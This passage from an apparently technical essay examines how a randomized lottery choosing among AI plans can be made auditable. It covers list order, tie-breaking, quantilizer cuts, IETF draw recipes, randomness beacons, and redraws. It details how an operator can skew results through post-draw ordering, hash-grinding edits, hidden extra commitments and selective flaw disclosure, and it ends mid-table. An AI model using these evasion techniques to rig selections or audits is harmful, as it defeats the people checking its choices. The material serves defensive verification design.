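All four orders are natural ways to print a list. Ordering the plans by number gives a different winner from ordering them by bound on 600 of the 1,000 seeds. Five plans can be ordered in 120 ways. An operator who could choose any of these orders after the draw could make P2, P3, P5 or P7 win on every seed, and P1 win on 90 per cent of seeds.

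Before the draw, the order of candidates doesn't affect anyone's chances, because an unknown seed is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line. The operator therefore has to publish an order and keep to it, but doesn't have to justify the choice.

### What "alphabetical" leaves open

Publishing an ordered list is more precise than naming a sorting rule, because the same rule can be applied in different ways. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, draws ten members of its nominating committee by lottery each year. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) lists 192 people in what looks like alphabetical order by surname. But de Dios, in 't Velt and zhou come at the end, after Zundel, presumably because the software sorted capital letters before small ones. Ignoring capitalization would have moved more than 150 people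 by at least one place.

The list also has five people called Li, six called Liu and five called Zhang, in no apparent order within each group. Reordering people within these three groups gives 5! × 6! × 5!, or about 10 million, lists that are all alphabetical by surname. An organiser who had promised only alphabetical order could have chosen among these lists after seeing the seed. This was not possible in the 2025 draw, because the chair had published the list "in the exact order" that the draw would use.

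### How a tie reaches other candidates

A tie-breaking rule can decide between candidates that are not tied. Suppose each plan's weight is also its score, only the four highest-scoring plans enter the draw, and P1 scores 15 instead of 10, which ties it with P7 for fourth place. The total weight is 90 and the seed 595 gives slot 53 whichever of the two the operator drops.

| Plan | Slots if P1 drops out | Slots if P7 drops out |
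|---|---|---|
| P1 | – | 0–14 |
| P2 | 0–29 | 15–44 |
| P3 | 30–49 | 45–64 |
| P5 | 50–74 | 65–89 |
| P7 | 75–89 | – |

Dropping P1 makes P5 the winner, and dropping P7 makes P3 the winner. Which of the two is dropped changes the winner for two thirds of all seeds, and in half of those cases neither possible winner is P1 or P7.

The damage spreads because P1 and P7 are at opposite ends of the list. If the operator lists the plans by score, highest first, whichever of the two remains gets the last fifteen slots and the other plans keep their slots. This works only because P1 and P7 have equal weights.

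Ordinary data handling produces exact ties. Suppose the operator rounds the certified bounds to one decimal place. Rounding by hand turns P7's 0.95 into 1.0, but many computers round it to 0.9 because they store 0.95 as a slightly smaller number. At 0.9, P7 ties with P2, and in a list ordered by bound, slot 59 goes to whichever of the two comes first.

The same candidate can also appear under two names. Eastlake (2024), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, a draft update of the IETF's rules, mentions volunteers who are listed twice after a change of name, and has the administrator disregard all but one entry. Suppose someone has entered P2 again as P9. With seed 595, P3 still wins if the operator keeps P2, but if the operator keeps P9 instead, the identical plan moves to the end of the list and slot 59 goes to P7. The manifest should therefore state which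 duplicate to keep.

### Splitting the probability at a quantile cut

Ties matter most for a quantilizer, which keeps the best-scoring candidates up to a fraction q of the base distribution, because a tie can fall exactly on the cut. An appendix by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, gives a definition that needs no arbitrary tie-breaking. With γ for the base distribution and t for the score at the cut, it amounts to this:

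```
t  =  the lowest score such that the candidates scoring above it
      have a total base probability of at most q

Q(a)  =  γ(a) / q                                    if a scores above t
Q(a)  =  γ(a) / q  ×  (q − γ(above t)) / γ(at t)     if a scores exactly t
Q(a)  =  0                                           if a scores below t
```

Each candidate above the cut gets its base probability divided by q. Together, these candidates use γ(above t) of the allowance q. Candidates tied at the cut share the remainder in proportion to their base probabilities, and candidates below the cut get zero probability.

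Suppose P1 moves 45 packages an hour instead of 40, which ties it with P2, and q is 0.8. P7, P3 and P5 score higher and use up 0.6 of that 0.8, leaving 0.2 for P1 and P2. Their base probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, a total of 0.4, so each keeps half of its base probability.

| Rule at the cut | P1's chance | P2's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank P2 above P1 | 0% | 25% |
| Rank P1 above P2 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
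| Split in proportion to the base distribution | 6.25% | 18.75% |

An arbitrary ranking can double P2's chance or exclude P1. Splitting between the tied candidates avoids having to choose a ranking. It also stays within the 1/q limit on how much likelier a candidate can become, because no tied candidate keeps more than its full base probability.

Splitting the remainder equally can break that limit, though it may sound fairer. With q = 0.9, the remainder is 0.3, and an equal split would give P1 0.15/0.9, or 16.7 per cent, which is above its 1/q limit of 11.1 per cent.

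The manifest has to fix the precision of the scores, because the formula doesn't determine what counts as a tie. If P2 scores 45.0001 and P1 scores 45, P2 ranks above P1 and receives the whole remainder when q is 0.8. The manifest also needs a list order, because the formula produces only probabilities.

### Numbers that never change

The IETF handles changes in the list by freezing the numbering. Under Eastlake's draft, the administrator publishes the list early enough for people to dispute it, then freezes it at a deadline. Anyone whose eligibility is still in doubt keeps their place, and the administrator skips them if they are drawn and prove ineligible. Anyone who complains after the deadline about being left off is too late, even if the delay wasn't their fault.

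Adding or removing a single name can change the whole result. The method divides a long hash value by the number of people on the list and uses the remainder to find a position. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) sets out the July 2026 draw in full. There were 168 volunteers, and the first value led to position 21. With 167 names, the same value would have led to position 45, and with 169 names, to position 39.

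An AI operator can apply the same rule by numbering every candidate on arrival and reserving slots for each one whose verdict is still pending. In the warehouse, P6 would hold slots 85 to 104 of 120, whether or not a proof was ever found. Seed 595 would give slot 71 and select P5 in either case. P6's verdict would matter only on the 166 seeds that land in its slots. By contrast, when a longer time limit added P6 to the list after the draw, the winner changed on 348 seeds.

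With frozen numbering, the operator can still choose the numbers beforehand, which is harmless if the seed is unpredictable. The main drawback is that the draw may select an ineligible candidate, so the procedure needs a rule for what happens then.

### Sorting by hash

Another approach does not number the candidates. *A Verifiable Random Selection Process* (Thomson, 2023) proposes hashing each candidate's label together with the random value after the draw, then sorting the results. *Candidate Selection* (Hoffman, 2023) describes a similar method and treats the candidates as an unordered set. In Hoffman's worked example, six winners of the Nobel Prize in Literature compete for three places, and the three with the highest hashes are Kazuo Ishiguro, Louise Glück and Peter Handke. If Glück withdrew, the other candidates' hashes would stay the same, and Olga Tokarczuk, who was fourth, would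 get a place.

Hoffman handles weights with numbered entries, as in the tax-audit example. If the warehouse operator did this, P6's late arrival would change the winner for about one seed in six, and the new winner would always be P6. This works about as well as reserving slots, and the operator doesn't need to know in advance which candidates might join. The IETF has stayed with numbered lists, and Thomson's draft expired without becoming a standard.

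Sorting candidates by the hashes of their labels makes the order depend on the exact characters in each label. Thomson points out that two labels can look identical on a screen but consist of different characters, which would give them different hashes. The operator could use the hash of each candidate's file as its label, but then a supplier could get a new label by adding a blank space to the file.

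How much a supplier gains by editing its file to change the hash depends on what the hash is used for. Suppose the operator breaks the tie between P1 and P7 before the draw by keeping the plan whose file has the lower hash. P7's supplier can try a thousand trivial edits before the freeze and submit the version with the lowest hash. If P1's supplier doesn't do the same, P7 wins the tie with probability 1000/1001, even if its supplier knows nothing about the seed.

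Including the seed in the hash prevents this if the seed has enough possible values. In his example, Hoffman takes the seed from the closing value of a British share index, whose last three digits are hard to predict. He estimates that a candidate with a lot of freedom over their name could raise their chance by up to 0.1 per cent. That seems right for a candidate who chooses a name to win on a single closing value, but too low for one who tests each possible name against all thousand combinations of the last three digits. With five equally weighted candidates and the other four names already public, the best of a million spellings should win on about 25 per cent of values instead of 20.

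Hoffman relies on the administrator to approve each name, which leaves people little room to experiment. People have far more room to experiment with a file containing a plan or a model, so the operator should freeze the files before the draw and use a seed with too many possible values for anyone to test a meaningful share of them.

### A second random value

The operator can also break ties with a separate random value. Most experience with this comes from school admissions, because schools often sort many applicants into a few priority groups. According to *Breaking Ties* (2021), many New York City programmes order applicants by priority group and then by lottery number. Some programmes that rank applicants on other criteria, such as auditions, also allow shared ranks and use the lottery number to order applicants who share a rank.

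A selection procedure can use the same random number for every tie or draw separate ones. New York gives each student a single lottery number for all programmes, while Chile draws a separate one for each school. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026) reports that in New York, 71.8 per cent of the luckiest tenth of students get their first choice, compared with 13.3 per cent of the unluckiest tenth. The shares left without a place are 1.5 and 44.1 per cent. In Chile, the gap in first-choice placements is only 16 percentage points, because a bad draw at one school doesn't carry over to the next.

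Neither a single lottery for all ties nor a fresh lottery for each is clearly better. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) shows that, under the most common assignment method, either can leave room to make some students better off without harming others or violating any school's priorities. A single lottery can reduce the choices open to the authority. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) notes that if schools have no priorities of their own and share one lottery, three well-known assignment methods all give the same result. An AI operator could defend using one random value for all ties or a fresh value for each, so it has to commit to one approach in advance. For a series of lotteries, fresh values seem better, since a single fixed ranking would let the same supplier win every tie.

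The value must also stay unknown until the candidates are final. *The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (2026) studies students who learn their lottery number before applying and choose schools to suit it. Similarly, a supplier who knew that P7 would lose its tie with P1 could adjust P7 slightly to avoid the tie.

Using the seed directly as the second value is simplest, but it can distort the odds. Suppose the operator drops P1 if the seed is below 500 and P7 otherwise, so that each has an even chance of being dropped. Seeds below 500 give slots 0 to 44, which belong to P2 and P3 when P1 is out. The remaining seeds give slots 45 to 89, which belong to P3 and P5 when P7 is out. P1 and P7 can therefore never win, although each should have a chance of about 8 per cent. The operator can avoid this by hashing the seed together with a label fixed in the manifest, such as "tie for fourth place",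 and using the result only for that tie.

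## Turning the seed into a choice

The operator also has to fix the formula that turns the seed into a slot, because even with the same five plans, order and weights, the seed 595 can select different plans depending on the formula. The warehouse lottery scales the seed to the length of the list, which gives slot 59 and selects P3. Many programmers would instead divide the seed by the number of slots and keep the remainder. With 100 slots, that gives slot 95 and selects P7.

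Both rules give every slot exactly ten of the 1,000 seeds, so they are equally fair, but they choose different plans on 780 seeds. An operator can raise P5's chance from 25 to 45 per cent by picking the rule after the draw, slightly more than two independent variants would give.

Brandão (2021) makes the general point in *Randomness Beacon Applications* that the public can audit a random choice only if someone has also precisely specified the deterministic process that uses the randomness.

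### The IETF's recipe

Since 1997 the IETF has randomly selected its nominating committee with an algorithm that anyone can replay. Before that, a member of the clergy drew names on slips of paper from a container for the first three years, and the chair's spouse did so in the fourth. The current version of the algorithm, RFC 3797, dates from 2004. Eastlake's draft revision of June 2024 expired that December, and the IETF still used the 2004 version in July 2026. In 2003 the body that assigns internet identifiers also used the IETF's method to choose "xn--", the prefix for web addresses in non-Latin scripts, so that speculators could not easily register such names in advance.

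The organiser starts by naming future sources of random numbers and the order in which to use them. In IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026), the chair named four lotteries on 8 July, the day of the earliest draw. IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers* (2026) gives the results and the way the chair rewrote them:

| Source | Numbers as reported | Numbers as rewritten |
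|---|---|---|
| New Zealand Lotto | 10, 21, 22, 26, 37, 40, bonus 15 | 10.15.21.22.26.37.40./ |
| US Powerball | 12, 29, 37, 43, 55, 18 | 12.18.29.37.43.55./ |
| EuroMillions | 2, 14, 28, 33, 48, 8, 10 | 2.8.10.14.28.33.48./ |
| Lotterywest (Western Australia) | 12, 37, 6, 28, 24, 25 | 6.12.24.25.28.37./ |

The organiser writes each number in a standard form because the next step is a hash, which treats 7, 07 and 7.0 as unrelated inputs. This form has no unnecessary zeros and puts a full stop after the whole part, which keeps 1 and 23 distinct from 12 and 3. The organiser also sorts the numbers within each source, because some outlets report a lottery in the order drawn and others in numerical order. A slash marks the end of each source, and the organiser joins the four resulting strings in the announced order.

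The organiser has to fill ten places from one lottery string, so they hash the string with a counter that goes up by one each time. Eastlake's draft does this with HMAC-SHA-256, a standard way of hashing a message with a key, using the lottery string as the key and the counter as the message. RFC 3797 uses an older hash function, MD5, and puts the counter on both sides of the string. People can make two files with the same MD5 hash, which makes MD5 unsafe for commitments. That gives people little help here, because nobody chooses the lottery numbers.

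The recipe then divides each hash by the number of people still on the list and adds one to the remainder, because positions start at 1. The result is the winner's position. In 2026, the list had 168 people and the first remainder was 20, so the person at position 21 won. Each winner is removed from the list so that nobody can win twice, which meant the next hash was divided by 167. The fourth remainder was 89, which selected the 90th person still on the list. That person was number 93 on the original list, because the three people already removed had lower numbers.

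### Gaps in the recipe

In 2026 the chair sorted New Zealand's bonus ball in with the other six numbers. In Eastlake's worked example, a lottery's extra number is a separate source, which here would give 10.21.22.26.37.40./15./ and a different hash. The chair's announcement had listed the bonus ball with the other six, which supports the chair's reading, but someone unhappy with the result could still have argued for the alternative.

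Eastlake's draft settles any ambiguity by referring readers to its example program, but the text and the program don't fully agree. In the text, the organiser sorts multiple values from any source, while the program sorts whole numbers and leaves decimals in the order the user types them. The draft's table of examples also writes 42 without the final full stop that its own rule requires. In 2023, Hoffman, who wrote the simpler *Candidate Selection* method, reported in the IETF's *NomCom selection* mailing-list thread that a colleague had trouble implementing RFC 3797 and that the revision had the same pitfalls. These are small flaws in a method that many people have used and checked for two decades. A warehouse operator who writes a new mapping for a single draw will probably make more mistakes.

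Naming one program as the authority is still a good idea. It may contain a bug, but the bug would be the same for everyone, and nobody could choose between interpretations of the procedure once the seed is known.

### Sources that change under the organiser

Share prices and trading volumes have been the most troublesome sources. Eastlake lists trading suspensions, mergers, delistings, share splits and companies that trade on several markets as complications. Prices may change from fractions to decimals, and an exchange that used to publish volumes in thousands may switch to hundreds, so the organiser has to decide whether to round. Eastlake warns that even an organiser who provides for every past problem may meet a new one.

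Once a problem with a source appears, it is usually too late to name other sources. The organiser can only choose a reasonable interpretation after the draw and rely on everyone's good faith. Eastlake therefore recommends large government lotteries, whose organisers take great care over timing and randomness. Three or four sources are enough, and more than five are too many, because each extra source might be late or cancelled.

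The last source to report should supply a lot of the randomness. Otherwise, somebody with a little influence over it could wait for the other results, work out which final value would suit them and try to bring it about. The sources' timing also has to fit the rest of the procedure. In the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025), the chair rescheduled the sources after complaints so that all would report after the deadline for contesting the list. Under the earlier schedule, people could have known part of the seed while names could still change.

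A randomness beacon avoids the formatting problems because it publishes fixed-length values in one format. The operator still has to specify which value to use, and "the next one" is too vague. This problem came up in NoCherry, a protocol for owners of private data, such as secret test questions for AI models (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026, *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*). The owner commits to the whole dataset and registers the commitment with several independent servers. A later beacon value then determines which items the owner must reveal.

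NoCherry's beacon, drand, publishes a value every three seconds. If each server uses the next value after the commitment reaches it, servers that receive it at slightly different times can end up with different values. In tests with three servers, this happened in about a third of trials when arrival times were one second apart. NoCherry therefore has the owner write the number of the current beacon round into the commitment. Every server then uses the value from two rounds later or rejects the commitment as late. With this rule, every server used the same round for each of the 807 accepted submissions.

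An AI developer does not need to work within seconds, so it can name a beacon round several days ahead. The manifest should name the beacon, give the round number, and state what happens if the beacon publishes nothing.

### Uneven mappings

A thousand seeds divide evenly into 100 slots, but not into most other numbers of slots. Suppose P1 has a weight of 8 instead of 10, so that the list has 98 slots. Since 1,000 is 10 × 98 + 20, 20 slots must get 11 seeds each while the other 78 get 10. The remainder rule gives the extra seeds to the first 20 slots (0 to 19), while scaling spreads them across the list.

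| Plan | Fair share of 1,000 seeds | Seeds under the remainder rule | Seeds under scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 81.6 | 88 | 82 |
| P2 | 306.1 | 312 | 306 |
| P3 | 204.1 | 200 | 204 |
| P5 | 255.1 | 250 | 255 |
| P7 | 153.1 | 150 | 153 |

The remainder rule raises P1's chance by about 8 per cent of its fair value and lowers the chances of the last three plans. The order of the list can therefore affect the odds, and an operator who knows this can put a favourite first. Scaling keeps every plan within one seed of its fair share, however many slots it holds, because rounding affects only the two ends of its stretch.

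Rejection sampling removes the unevenness altogether. The operator discards any seed from 980 to 999 and applies the remainder rule to the other 980, which gives every slot exactly ten seeds. One draw in fifty needs another value. The manifest has to specify how to get that value, for example by hashing the old seed with a counter, so that the operator never decides whether to try again. Karamuk and colleagues select their samples this way.

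Solberg (2026) also uses rejection sampling in *Sable*, a system for proving that a language model with known weights produced a given text. Its proofs depend on random numbers below 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, so the program draws 31-bit numbers and discards those that are too large, about one in 128.

Rejection can also produce the weights. The operator picks one of the five plans with equal probability, then either keeps it or starts over. It keeps P1 one time in three, P2 always, P3 two times in three, P5 five times in six and P7 half the time. This gives exactly the original odds of 10, 30, 20, 25 and 15, and takes one and a half attempts on average. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) uses rejection to turn evenly distributed randomness into any desired distribution. For the warehouse, rejection is one more fair mapping, and it would usually select a different winner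 from the others.

### Large seeds

The simpler fix is to have far more seeds than slots. Sable picks each token (a word or part of a word) of a language model's answer by scaling, as the warehouse does, but with about a billion possible values instead of a thousand. Each token's chance of being picked is then within a billionth of what it should be.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lets customers check that a company ran the model it advertised by testing a random sample of the computation. To choose each sample, it multiplies a 192-bit random number by the size of the pool, divides by 2¹⁹² and drops the fraction. The bias in each choice can't exceed the size of the pool divided by 2¹⁹². Song adds this up over every sample in a proof, gets a total of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁷, or less than one part in 10³², and checked the bound by machine. The remainder rule is also harmless with seeds this large. The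 IETF divides a 128-bit hash by 168 and uses the remainder, and the imbalance is far too small to affect anybody.

The large number must come from a source with enough randomness. Hashing a three-digit seed gives a 256-bit number, but there are still only a thousand possible results. In the warehouse, hashing would even make the draw less fair, because it would scatter the thousand seeds haphazardly over the slots, and P1's count would typically miss its fair share by about seven seeds. With 40 random bits, or about a trillion equally likely seeds, the error becomes negligible. Eastlake estimates that when ten people are drawn from a list of 200, each person's chance is then typically within about a thousandth of a per cent of the right value. The five main Powerball numbers supply about 24 bits, so two such lotteries are enough.

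### A random number for each plan

Scaling has a drawback that a larger seed doesn't fix. All the plans lie on one number line, so lowering P1's weight from 10 to 8 can change the winner from one of the other plans to another.

FlashProve-Next avoids most of this when it checks how a model picked its next token. Its rule builds on Gumbel-max, which gives every option a random number, combines it with the option's weight and takes the highest result. The warehouse version would hash the seed with each plan's label to get a number u between 0 and 1, and the plan with the lowest value of −ln(u) / weight would win. Each plan's chance is still its weight divided by the total, but lowering P1's weight can now change the winner only by making P1 lose a draw it would have won. That would happen on about 1.8 per cent of seeds. As with Hoffman's sorting by hash, the order of the list doesn't matter.

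Song tested how much this helps by applying the same random numbers to two slightly different sets of artificial weights for 4,096 tokens and counting how often they led to the same token. The tokens matched 55 per cent of the time with a single line and 95 per cent with a separate random number for each token. For the largest differences in weight that Song tried, the figures were 21 and 59 per cent. FlashProve-Next divides the tokens into groups of 32, with one random number for each group and a short line inside it, because proving a separate random number for every token would take too much computation. With this method, the tokens matched 87 per cent of the time for the small differences.

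The drawback is that two computers may round the logarithm differently. Song avoids this by committing to tables of logarithms and random noise, and by using whole numbers for nearly everything else. An AI lottery gains little from this method if its list and weights are on record before the draw, because both are already fixed. Scaling seems better there, as anyone can check it with a pocket calculator or, for a long seed, a few lines of code. Separate random numbers make more sense if candidates might still drop out after the draw.

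### Same rule, different program

A rule that is clear in words can still give different results in software. With seed 290, the warehouse formula gives 290 × 100 / 1000, which is exactly 29. A program that first divides 290 by 1000 and then multiplies by 100 will usually get 28.999999999999996, because computers can't store 0.29 exactly. Dropping the fraction then gives slot 28. Both slots belong to P2, so the error doesn't change the choice here, but it would if a boundary between two plans fell between those slots. Multiplying first and using only whole numbers avoids the problem.

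New versions of a method are a bigger risk. Eastlake's draft began with MD5, then switched to SHA-256 in its fourth version and HMAC-SHA-256 in its fifth. Each change was sensible, but each would have produced a different committee from the same lottery numbers. The latest version still has a sentence about MD5 beside a worked example that uses SHA-256. A manifest that specifies only "the IETF method" therefore lets the operator choose among at least three variants, each backed by a respectable document. Their results are practically independent because the hashes are unrelated.

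The same danger arises if the operator calls a programming language's built-in function for picking a random item. The library's maintainers may change the mapping between the commitment and the draw, or between the draw and an outsider's attempt to repeat it. The operator should instead write out the arithmetic and fix the exact version of everything the arithmetic relies on. Song gives the token rule a name and a version number, and treats any added option as a new version. Solberg computes the tables behind Sable's choices so precisely that they come out the same on every machine.

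Encoding needs the same care, because a program hashes bytes and a number can be written as bytes in several ways. The seed 595 could be three characters of text or a two-byte number, with the two bytes in either order. NoCherry's specification fixes all such details and includes test vectors, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs. Karamuk and colleagues report that an independently written implementation agreed with theirs on the test vectors and on random inputs. For items of varying length, Song and Solberg put each item's length in front of it, so two different sets of items can never produce the same string. Song's format for customers' requests also distinguishes a missing entry from an empty one.

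Useful test vectors for the warehouse would include 595, which must give P3, and the seeds on either side of each boundary, such as 599 and 600. An outsider who gets all of them right has probably understood the rule.

### Binding the seed to the manifest

So far the same random value would serve any lottery that used it. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a procedure that ties it to one. The organiser publishes a statement S in advance, which explains the deterministic operation and names the future beacon value R that it will use. As Karamuk and colleagues report the construction, the seed is then Hash(S ‖ R), where ‖ means joining the two. NoCherry does the same with the hash of the data owner's commitment in place of S. For an AI lottery, S would be the hash of the manifest:

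```
seed  =  SHA-256( label ‖ hash of the manifest ‖ beacon value )

slot  =  ⌊ seed × total weight / 2²⁵⁶ ⌋
```

The label is a fixed phrase such as "main draw", which keeps this seed separate from the value used to break ties. The brackets in the second line mean dropping the fraction. As with any outside seed, the manifest has to be on record before anyone can know the beacon value.

Binding prevents lotteries that share a beacon value from having linked results. If a developer ran ten lotteries from one beacon value without it, all ten would land at the same point along their lists, and a supplier whose plans always came last would win all of them or none. Yeoh and colleagues add a context label to the hash in their protocol to prevent a similar problem, in which two customers who submit the same input at the same time could reuse one random result.

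Binding also prevents the operator from aiming a change at a particular winner. With an unbound seed of 595, the operator could work out that lowering P1's weight to 8 would make P5 win. With a bound seed, changing the weight changes the manifest's hash and therefore the seed, so the new winner could be any of the five plans.

Sable does this for every answer a language model gives. Its seed is a hash of a fixed label, a random number from the customer, the commitment to the model's weights, a hash of the customer's prompt, and the decoding policy. The policy sets how much randomness the model uses to choose words, the maximum length of the answer, and the tokens that end it. A company that swaps in a cheaper model or changes the policy gets a different seed, so it can't present its output as the result of the original draw. The customer's number replaces the beacon value. This suits a dispute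 between two parties, but in a public lottery nobody with an interest in the result should supply the number.

A secret key is a poor replacement for the beacon. With a verifiable random function, the key-holder could turn the manifest's hash into a random-looking value and prove it correct. But the key determines every such value in advance, and Yeoh and colleagues point out that a key-holder who colludes with whoever chooses the input can compute many results and use the best one.

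A drawback of binding is that trivial edits matter, as they do when the seed comes from the manifest's hash alone. An operator who wants a different winner only has to add a blank space, whereas with an unbound seed they would have to change something real, such as a weight or a limit. If the operator has quietly recorded ten manifests that differ only in their spacing and can choose which one to present after the beacon value appears, P5's chance rises from 25 to 94 per cent, and all ten pass every check of the arithmetic. Sable would have the same weakness if a company could still set the maximum length after seeing the customer's number, since 1,000 and 1,001 tokens give unrelated seeds. Solberg has the verifier check the policy and the weight commitment before anything else.

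Binding therefore helps only if outsiders can verify that exactly one manifest was on record before the beacon value appeared. NoCherry's servers, for example, accept only one commitment per name. If nobody can rule out a second manifest, an unbound beacon value is safer, because the operator then needs variants that differ in substance, which outsiders have some chance of spotting.

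## Redraws, vetoes and errors found after the draw

Even when exactly one manifest is on record, an operator who may reject the result can still influence it. Suppose the operator wants a plan that has probability p of winning and may call up to k redraws, each with a fresh seed. Because every draw has its own seed, the k + 1 draws count as independent variants, and the chance of success is

```
1 − (1 − p)^(k + 1)
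```

With four redraws, a 5 per cent chance becomes 22.6 per cent. The table assumes that a rejected plan goes back into the pool.

| Redraws allowed | A plan with a 5% chance | P5, if the operator wants it | P2, if the operator wants to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 43.8% | 9% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 57.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 22.6% | 76.3% | 0.24% |

A redraw biases the selection only when the decision to reject a result depends on which plan won, and outsiders usually see only the stated reason for the rejection. If the operator instead discarded every second result without looking at it, each plan would keep its original chance of being selected.

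### Redraws that nobody announces

An operator may be able to redraw without permission. Karamuk and colleagues analyse this for the owner of a private dataset of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, who has to reveal a random sample of 100. The sample misses all ten bad items with probability 0.35. But the owner can register several commitments to the same data that differ only in the order of the items, the secrets mixed into the hashes or a dummy item. The beacon value then picks a different sample from each, and the owner publishes the one that looks best. With five commitments, the owner is caught only if all five samples contain a bad item, so the chance of escape rises to 1 − 0.65⁵, or 0.88.

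Heavier penalties can't make up for hidden attempts at the draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if an audit catches a single bad item 10 per cent of the time, a penalty of nine times the gain is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating. With five hidden attempts, the audit catches the owner only once in 100,000 times, and the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

The NoCherry protocol allows only one commitment per name. The name consists of the owner's public key, a label and a sequence number. The auditor fixes it in advance, along with a list of servers that must all record the commitment. An honest server refuses a second, different commitment under the same name. Since the auditor demands a receipt from every server on the list, one honest server is enough to prevent two valid commitments, even if all the others collude with the owner.

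An owner who dislikes the sample can still try to abandon the draw. The beacon value is public, so the owner knows the sample before the auditor has seen any receipts. The owner can then withhold the receipts, blame a server that didn't respond and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse is believable because servers do miss commitments. In tests with artificial delays, 14 of 140 attempts failed to reach all three servers in time, even with the more reliable of two timing methods.

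To close this gap, the auditor asks every server directly for any commitment under the name. If a server has one that the owner signed, the auditor audits that commitment, and the audit fails unless the owner produces all the receipts and every selected item. The owner may switch to a new name only if every server answers and none lists the old one. An honest owner therefore fails the audit when one server has a real fault, instead of getting a second attempt. The rule also does not protect an auditor who accepts any name or key, because an owner can easily create new keys.

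An AI lottery could use almost the same rule. The operator would announce the name of the draw and the list of servers before the candidates come in, and the first complete manifest under that name would count. Yeoh and colleagues are more lenient toward customers who start several sampling runs in parallel and choose among them. Whoever checks the result names a time and uses the first run that appears after it. Extra runs don't void anything, but someone who can influence which run finishes first has a little control over the result.

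A party can also veto a draw by staying silent. In one method that Educated Guesswork describes, several parties create the seed together by committing to random numbers and then revealing them. The last party to reveal can work out the result first and then withhold its number. If that leads to a new round, the party effectively gets a redraw. The post suggests relying on parties with a reputation to lose. An operator can similarly lose or refuse to open a commitment, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish this and assume the worst about the missing file. In a lottery it isn't obvious what the worst would be, so the manifest has to state what happens if a commitment isn't opened.

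### When a real flaw appears

Forbidding all redraws, which the discussion so far seems to support, could require an operator to deploy a plan it knows is dangerous. Suppose seed 595 has selected P3, and an engineer then notices that P3's robots will block a fire exit every night. The collision specification doesn't forbid that, so the operator would have to deploy P3 even though the procedure exists for safety. An operator that had promised to follow the draw whatever happened ought to break that promise.

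In its discussion of the tax-audit lottery, Educated Guesswork disagrees and would allow no changes once the seed is known, even to correct errors. Otherwise, someone who finds an error early could wait for the result, then disclose the error or keep quiet depending on who was selected.

This is hard to police because everything the person discloses may be true. Suppose the operator favours P5 and knows of serious flaws in both P2 and P5. If P2 wins, the operator reports its flaw, P2 drops out, and P5 has a 25 in 70 chance in the new draw. If P5 wins, the operator says nothing. P5's overall chance is then about 36 per cent, but it would have been zero if the operator had reported both flaws before the draw. An ambiguous sentence in the manifest can help the operator even more. An operator who has noticed one can wait and point it out only if P5 loses. If the ambiguity voids the draw, this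 raises P5's chance from 25 to 44 per cent.

Both arguments have merit, but they mostly concern different decisions. The fire-exit case shows that somebody must be able to stop a plan. Educated Guesswork's argument is a reason not to let that person influence what replaces it. A manifest can allow people to stop a deployment at any time, on good evidence, and still set in advance what happens next. In the example, reporting P2's flaw helps the operator only because it leads to a new draw that P5 can win.

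No replacement rule deals with the operator's silence about P5. The manifest can require a signed list of known flaws before the draw, so that hiding a flaw is at least a breach if the flaw comes out later. Letting outsiders test the candidates before the draw is probably more effective because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty.

### Disqualified or unwilling

The IETF's committee lottery has dealt with rejected results for years, because some of the people it selects turn out to be ineligible or don't want the job. Under Eastlake's draft, the administrator simply applies a rule when a selected volunteer is ineligible, appears twice on the list or would exceed the limit on members with the same sponsor. The draw has already produced a longer ordered list than needed, so the next person on it gets the place. The administrator should announce who dropped out and why.

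If the next person on the list automatically replaced a selected volunteer who declined, the volunteer could decline in order to give that person the seat. Eastlake reports that people disagree about whether this is a problem. The draft therefore offers an optional extra draw among the remaining volunteers, which also covers people who don't reply by the deadline.

The administrator prepares the extra randomness beforehand to avoid waiting for another set of lotteries. They choose a secret value, hash it repeatedly, about twenty times, and publish only the final hash. If they need a replacement, they reveal the second-to-last hash and combine it with the original lottery numbers. Anyone can hash the revealed value once and check that the result matches the published hash. Volunteers can't predict the replacement because they can't work out the second-to-last hash from the published one.

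But the administrator can predict it, because they know the whole chain. Thomson's draft uses the same device and notes the weakness. Once the lottery numbers are out, the person running the selection knows who the substitute would be, and could bring about a substitution by making little effort to reach the original choice. Thomson's alternative is to repeat the whole process with fresh public randomness, which may take too long.

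Replacements can be frequent. Eastlake reports that one of the first ten people selected for the 2022–23 committee didn't confirm in time, despite the administrator's attempts to reach them. The eleventh declined, the twelfth would have been the third member with the same sponsor, the thirteenth declined and the fourteenth accepted. Under the draft's rules, filling that seat would have taken three extra draws.

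A supplier can withdraw its AI plan after the draw. If one supplier had entered both P3 and P5, and the draw ranked P3 first and P5 second, the supplier could make P5 win by withdrawing P3. Thomson would let the administrator skip an option only because of known constraints, disqualifications or other factors that nobody could have influenced. A licence that expired before the draw would meet that test, but a supplier's change of mind or a vague concern from the operator's own safety team would not.

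Thomson's worked example also shows a drawback of sticking to a list of exclusions. A committee that can't agree on paint colours rules out a list of colours it considers blue, then draws "lavenderblush" for the walls. The paint supplier can't provide enough of it, and the substitute is "aqua". Some people object that aqua is basically blue, but it stands because it isn't on the list. That result is tolerable for a wall, but an operator choosing an AI system needs some way to reject a hazard that nobody thought to list.

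### What should replace a rejected plan

The manifest could send a rejected result to the next plan on a drawn list, to a new draw, to a fixed default or to nobody. These options differ in how much they offer an operator who wants P5 and can reject one result:

| Rule after a rejection | Highest chance for P5 | What the operator knows when rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Next plan on the drawn list | 49% | Exactly who replaces the winner |
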